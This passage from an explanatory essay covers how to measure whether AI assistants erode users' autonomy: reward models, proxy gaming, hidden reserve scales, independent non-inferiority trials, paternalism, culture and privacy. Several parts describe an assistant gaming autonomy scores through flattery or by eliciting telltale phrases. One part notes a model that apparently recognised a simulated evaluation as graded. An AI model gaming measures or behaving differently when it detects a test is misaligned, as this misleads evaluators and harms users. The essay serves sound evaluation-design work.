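Real outcomes take a long time to appear, so developers are likely to reward something they can measure sooner. The easiest of the three options Anderson and colleagues describe is to score each reply for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. Researchers would first have to show that these qualities lead to better outcomes. Otherwise, developers would be training on something like HumanAgencyBench, whose makers warn against using its scores as targets.

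A more expensive option is to train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict how a conversation will eventually turn out, and to use its predictions as the reward. For autonomy, the reward model would read part of Ruth's conversation and predict her later questionnaire score. The assistant would then learn to raise the predicted score. If the reward model treated phrases like "I've decided" as signs of autonomy, the assistant could easily learn to elicit them. Mitchell and colleagues, who want to use signs in users' messages as a reward, warn that models which infer psychological scores from text provide only weak approximations that depend on the context, and say these models need to improve.

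Using a reward model to predict users' scores adds a second source of error. Suppose the predictions correlate at 0.33 with users' real scores across the 100 versions, and those scores again correlate at 0.5 with the true effect on autonomy. If the predictions are related to the true effect only through the scores, they correlate with it at 0.33 × 0.5, or about 0.17. The version with the highest predicted score would still be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on that score, but only about 0.4 above average in its true effect on autonomy.

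Anderson and colleagues mention potential-based shaping, which gives a model intermediate rewards without changing which behaviour earns the most overall. This would help with credit assignment, but they point out that it doesn't help developers specify the right goal. If praising Ruth earns a higher final score than asking for her opinion, shaping would only help the assistant learn to praise her sooner.

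The most expensive option is to collect people's later judgements and train on whole conversations, favouring those that left people with less regret or greater clarity. The developer then doesn't have to trace the outcome to particular replies, and the judgements come from people who have lived with their decisions. But Ruth doesn't regret giving up nursing, so the developer would use the conversations that put her off it as examples of good advice.

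## How could autonomy measures be used so that they stay informative?

Schools have faced a similar problem for decades, because their reputation and funding can depend on test scores. In 1991, Daniel Koretz and colleagues described a large American school district that had switched to a different standardised maths test. Third-graders' average fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then recovered over the next four years. The researchers gave the old test to a sample of classes, and they scored about half a school year lower than earlier classes had when it was the official test. Teachers had apparently learned to prepare students for whichever test counted, so the recovery overstated how much maths students had learned.

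The researchers could discover this because they had a second test that nobody had a reason to teach to. Evaluators of AI systems could borrow that idea and several others from education and medicine. Each protects against some ways of distorting an autonomy score but not others.

### A limit instead of a target

A developer can set a minimum autonomy score for new assistants instead of trying to maximize the score. This removes much of the reward for inflating it. In the earlier example of 100 versions, a version that asked users about their proudest decision just before the survey won about nine times out of ten. Suppose the developer instead rejects only versions that score more than one standard deviation below average, and chooses among the rest for reasons unrelated to the score. About 84 versions pass, so the version that asked the question has roughly a 1 in 84 chance of being chosen.

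But a developer whose assistant is close to failing still has a strong incentive to inflate its score. The developer's other criteria for choosing a version can also do harm. For example, if it releases the passing version that people use most, it may release the one that makes them most dependent.

### Keeping the questions from the developer

Anyone can read SDT's questionnaires online, so it is harder for evaluators to keep the questions secret as exam boards do. They can still withhold which scale they will use, who will get it and when. They could also keep a second scale in reserve, much as Koretz and colleagues used the old maths test, and give it to a small random sample of users each year. If scores rise on the familiar scale but not on the reserve one, the developer has probably improved the score more than its users' autonomy.

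Keeping the questionnaire secret works best against narrow tricks, such as having the assistant echo the wording of its statements. It does little against flattery or lowered expectations, which could raise scores on almost any autonomy questionnaire.

When evaluators use simulated users, the model may also recognise the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which an early version of the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. The model declined to make major life decisions for the user and kept suggesting a therapist and people in the user's life. Nobody had mentioned grading, but a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words described the conversation as a graded exercise. The model might behave just as well with a real user, but the test can't establish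 that. A trial with real users largely avoids the problem because their conversations resemble those of other users.

### Running the trial independently

If an outside institute chooses the participants and sends the surveys, the developer can't question people only on good days or recruit those who are easy to please. The institute should also register every trial publicly before it starts, as medical researchers do. Otherwise a developer could run many trials and publish only those that succeed. Suppose it tests 20 versions, each of which lowers autonomy by exactly the largest amount the rules allow. If each has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

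The institute must keep surveying people who stop using the assistant, and count them in their original group, so that the average score doesn't rise when unhappy users leave. Even an independent institute needs the developer's cooperation to assign people to different assistants, and it may be lenient with a company that could hire it again.

### Several measures with different weaknesses

A developer that wanted to inflate several measures would need several tricks, and might find it easier to improve the assistant. Flattery may raise Ruth's questionnaire score, but it won't help her compare two loans by herself. Coaching her on loans might improve her performance without making her resent the assistant's reminders any less.

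Using more measures also increases the chance of a false alarm. If an evaluator makes 12 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 46%. The evaluator should therefore choose in advance one or two results on which to base the conclusion, and use the others to explain them.

### A trial that used the BPNSFS

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a short trial with some of these features, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Participants answered the BPNSFS before and during the experiment, and again two weeks after it ended.

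The groups' autonomy scores did not differ significantly at the end of the experiment. Two weeks later, when everyone could use AI again, people who had given it up for two weeks scored 0.18 standard deviations higher (*p* = 0.025). The researchers suggest that effects on psychological needs may take longer to develop than the experiment lasted.

The finding is promising but uncertain. After correction for the number of outcomes, the autonomy result was right at the usual 5% threshold. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3, and studies that detect smaller effects than they were designed for tend to overestimate them. Participants also knew how long they had to abstain, and could earn $80 for two weeks but only $5.71 for one day. Some may have felt freer because they were proud of their self-control.

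Zhao and colleagues gave the comparison group one day without AI partly to keep dropout similar between the groups. This only partly worked, since 85.9% of the two-week group and 74.3% of the one-day group completed the survey at the end of the experiment. To check whether dropout had distorted those results, they repeated the analysis with more weight on the kinds of people who tended to leave, and got similar estimates.

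### A year with two assistants

Suppose a developer's current assistant asks for the user's view before it gives advice. The developer wants to replace it with one that recommends something at once and offers to carry it out. An institute could test the change in seven steps:

1. The institute registers its plan, including the results that will settle the matter and the largest loss it will accept. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* similarly recommends that studies specify what would count as an adverse change, and why, alongside possible benefits.
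2. It recruits people who want advice about money, work and relationships. Everyone uses the current assistant for two weeks, so that they all have something to rate.
3. Ruth answers the eight autonomy statements of the BPNSFS and the autonomy statements of the METUX scale for the life sphere, which ask how the assistant affects her life. She also lists decisions she wants to remain able to make without AI. She includes choosing a loan but not booking flights.
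4. The institute randomly assigns her to the current assistant or the new one. The two have the same name and appearance, and the developer's staff don't learn who is taking part.
5. She answers both scales again after 3, 6 and 12 months, even if she has stopped using the assistant.
6. After 12 months, she compares two unfamiliar loan offers without AI. Graders who don't know which assistant she had score her out of 100 for explaining the terms, working out the monthly cost and defending a choice.
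7. An interviewer asks whether she would make several of the year's decisions again, then shows her how the assistant had guided her and repeats the question. Interviews are expensive, so the institute might hold them with 100 randomly chosen people from each group.

The institute needs both scales because they can give different results. If users of the new assistant feel less free in general but don't blame the assistant, it is probably still the cause, and they haven't noticed. Random assignment makes it unlikely that something else in their lives is responsible.

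### How much loss to accept

The trial tests whether the new assistant is *non-inferior*, meaning not worse than the current one by more than a margin set in advance. The institute might set the margins at 0.08 points of autonomy satisfaction on the BPNSFS after 12 months (about 0.1 standard deviations) and 5 points on the loan task. If about 1,200 people per group finish, as the earlier calculations suggest, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in autonomy will extend about 0.06 points on either side of the estimate. The new assistant passes on autonomy only if the whole interval lies above −0.08.

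| Difference in autonomy (new minus current) | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.05 | Passes |
| −0.05 | −0.11 to 0.01 | Inconclusive, so the developer can't release it yet |
| −0.15 | −0.21 to −0.09 | Fails |

An ordinary test would find "no significant difference" in the middle row, and a developer could present this as good news. The non-inferiority rule requires the developer to show that any loss is small. Running a tiny trial wouldn't help, because the interval would be too wide to pass.

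A new assistant that lowers autonomy could be more likely to pass a trial if people don't stick to the assistant they were assigned. Suppose it lowers autonomy by 0.10 points, but half of its group go back to the old assistant. The measured loss would be 0.05 points, and the new assistant's chance of passing on autonomy would rise from under 1% to about 18%. The institute should therefore also analyse the people who kept using their assigned assistant, although they may be the people it suited best.

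In drug trials, researchers usually base the margin on how much better the existing drug is than a placebo, so that the new drug keeps most of that benefit. Nobody knows how much an assistant adds to autonomy compared with having no assistant, so a margin of 0.08 points is a value judgement that the institute has to defend. The institute should also compare every new model with the same reference model, because small permitted losses can add up over several releases.

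### Reading the results

| Felt autonomy | Performance without AI | Likely meaning | What the institute should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | No sign of a large loss, though users may have missed some steering | Check the interviews before approving |
| Falls | Holds | Pressure, alienation or unwanted dependence | Reject it and ask users what changed |
| Holds | Falls | Lost skill that users may not have noticed | Reject it, because users wanted to keep the skill |
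| Falls | Falls | Broad harm | Reject it |
| Rises | Falls | Willing delegation, flattery or lower standards | Reject it and use the interviews to find out which |

The last pattern is the easiest to misread. Suppose users of the new assistant score 0.12 points higher for autonomy but 8 points lower on the loan task. The higher autonomy score doesn't make up for the 8-point shortfall, which exceeds the 5-point margin. The developer could call the result a success because people feel freer and may have delegated a job they disliked, but the institute tested Ruth on loans because she had said she wanted to be able to choose one herself.

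The interviewer can then show Ruth her result and ask whether she minds. If the result shocks her, her high autonomy score probably depended on not knowing what she had lost. If she says she no longer cares about choosing loans, she may have delegated willingly, or the assistant may have changed what she wants. Ruth can't tell which by thinking about her own case, but the comparison group can help. If 40% of the new assistant's users have stopped caring about skills they listed at the start, compared with 15% of the current assistant's users, the new assistant probably caused much of the change.

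The surveys at 3 and 6 months show whether an effect is still growing. If felt autonomy rises at first and returns to its old level by December, the rise may have been due to novelty. If it is still falling in December, a narrow pass is weak evidence about the following year.

### Is it paternalistic?

A user who likes having an assistant decide things for her may object that nobody asked evaluators to protect her from it. This is a strong objection to any rule that limits how much people delegate, since they can delegate willingly. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), a paper on AI for emotional conversations, is more careful. It argues that reliance can preserve autonomy if the user freely asks for or endorses the guidance, her own goals shape it, and she evaluates the output before adopting it. It also recommends that developers make their autonomy thresholds transparent and let users adjust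 them. Ruth could then let the assistant handle flights entirely and have it ask for her opinion about loans.

The proposed trial respects her wishes in a similar way, because she chooses which skills she wants to keep. But rejecting an assistant could deprive people who would have chosen it with full knowledge of its effects. The developer could offer it as an option with a clear warning instead of making it the default.

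If thresholds are adjustable, someone who no longer trusts her own judgement may turn the protection off, perhaps because the assistant suggested it. The paternalism objection is weakest against limits on hidden steering. People can agree to guidance without hearing every detail of how it works, but Ruth would have to know about the commission to agree to it.

### Are the scales too Western?

The psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama argue that the idea that people act from their own inner values reflects middle-class American life, and that in many cultures acting well means responding to other people's expectations. In a 1999 experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, Anglo-American children were most motivated by tasks they had chosen themselves, while Asian American children were most motivated when they believed their mothers had chosen for them.

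SDT researchers reply that autonomy isn't the same as choosing, and that a child who trusts her mother can willingly adopt her mother's choice. Autonomy is linked to well-being in countries as different as South Korea, Turkey and Peru, which supports their view. But these links don't show how much weight people give autonomy when it conflicts with family duty. The reply also makes the theory harder to refute, because supporters can describe almost any contented obedience as willing.

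Mitchell and colleagues warn that AI safety evaluations and attempts to automate psychological scales have a Western bias, and they call for measures designed for particular cultures. Comparing two groups within one country avoids part of the problem, because an awkward translation should affect both groups alike. If Ruth's family always made financial decisions together, testing her alone on the loan task would measure a skill she had never needed, so she should be free to consult her relatives, but not the assistant.

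### Does it invade privacy?

A company that knew which users felt least in control of their lives could exploit them, for instance by selling them more help. The institute should therefore hold the individual answers and give the developer only group averages.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend *dynamic consent*, which lets people revise their permission during a study instead of signing one form at the start. This suits a year-long trial. Ruth might join when she mostly asks about spreadsheets and be asking about her partner by August. She should be able to keep answering the questionnaires while refusing to show anyone her conversations, even though the interviewer would then have less to show her.

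They also suggest local differential privacy, which adds random noise to data before it leaves a person's device. The institute could use it for questionnaire scores. If the noise varied as much as people's real scores do, nobody could infer much from any one of Ruth's scores, but the trial would need about two and a half times as many people. Eight ratings may not need this much protection, since they reveal much less about her than a year of conversations.

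### Permission to use the scales

Because SDT's questionnaires are copyrighted, a developer would need written permission from the Center for Self-Determination Theory to use the BPNSFS or the METUX scales for a release decision. If a developer paid a university to run the trial, the university should ask whether that counts as commercial use. A developer could write its own statements instead, but it would have to validate them first.

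### What developers and legislators have adopted

Anthropic and OpenAI now test for qualities related to autonomy, but their tests score what a model does in conversation, not what users report. In the audit that Anthropic describes in its system card, one AI model probes the model under test in about 4,100 simulated sessions, and another scores the results on several dozen qualities. These include "supporting user autonomy", which covers behaviour that supports users' independent action and decision-making. Anthropic regards the scores as useful mainly for comparing models. It released Mythos 5.1 even though that model did worse on this quality than the earlier Claude Opus 5, so evidently a new model didn't have to match the best earlier score. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also commits Anthropic to being open about where Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended, but not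 to meeting a threshold.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* adds emotional reliance to the company's standard safety tests for future models. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, AI graders check whether replies break the company's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. OpenAI has since included the test in its pre-release safety review of GPT-5.1. A model could pass while its users gradually stopped making their own financial decisions, because people can depend on advice without emotional attachment.

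Outside the companies, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues) presents a public benchmark led by the MIT Media Lab. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) dates its launch to October 2026. The researchers tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations and found that many were weak at supporting users' own learning and agency. On learning and skill development, models avoided undesirable behaviour in only 16.3% of evaluations. The project publishes its results as an "AI Nutrition Label", which may embarrass a developer but doesn't oblige it to change anything. The models' rankings also changed with the weight given to each measure, which is another reason not to set a limit on a single combined score.

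The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), published by Virginia's Division of Legislative Services, recommends reintroducing legislation on chatbots. Its principles include mandatory transparency, independent public oversight, and user choice and autonomy. The recommendations don't bind any company. Even if legislators adopted them, transparency alone wouldn't be enough for a trial like Ruth's, because an outside institute would still need the developer to provide both assistants and keep them running for a year.
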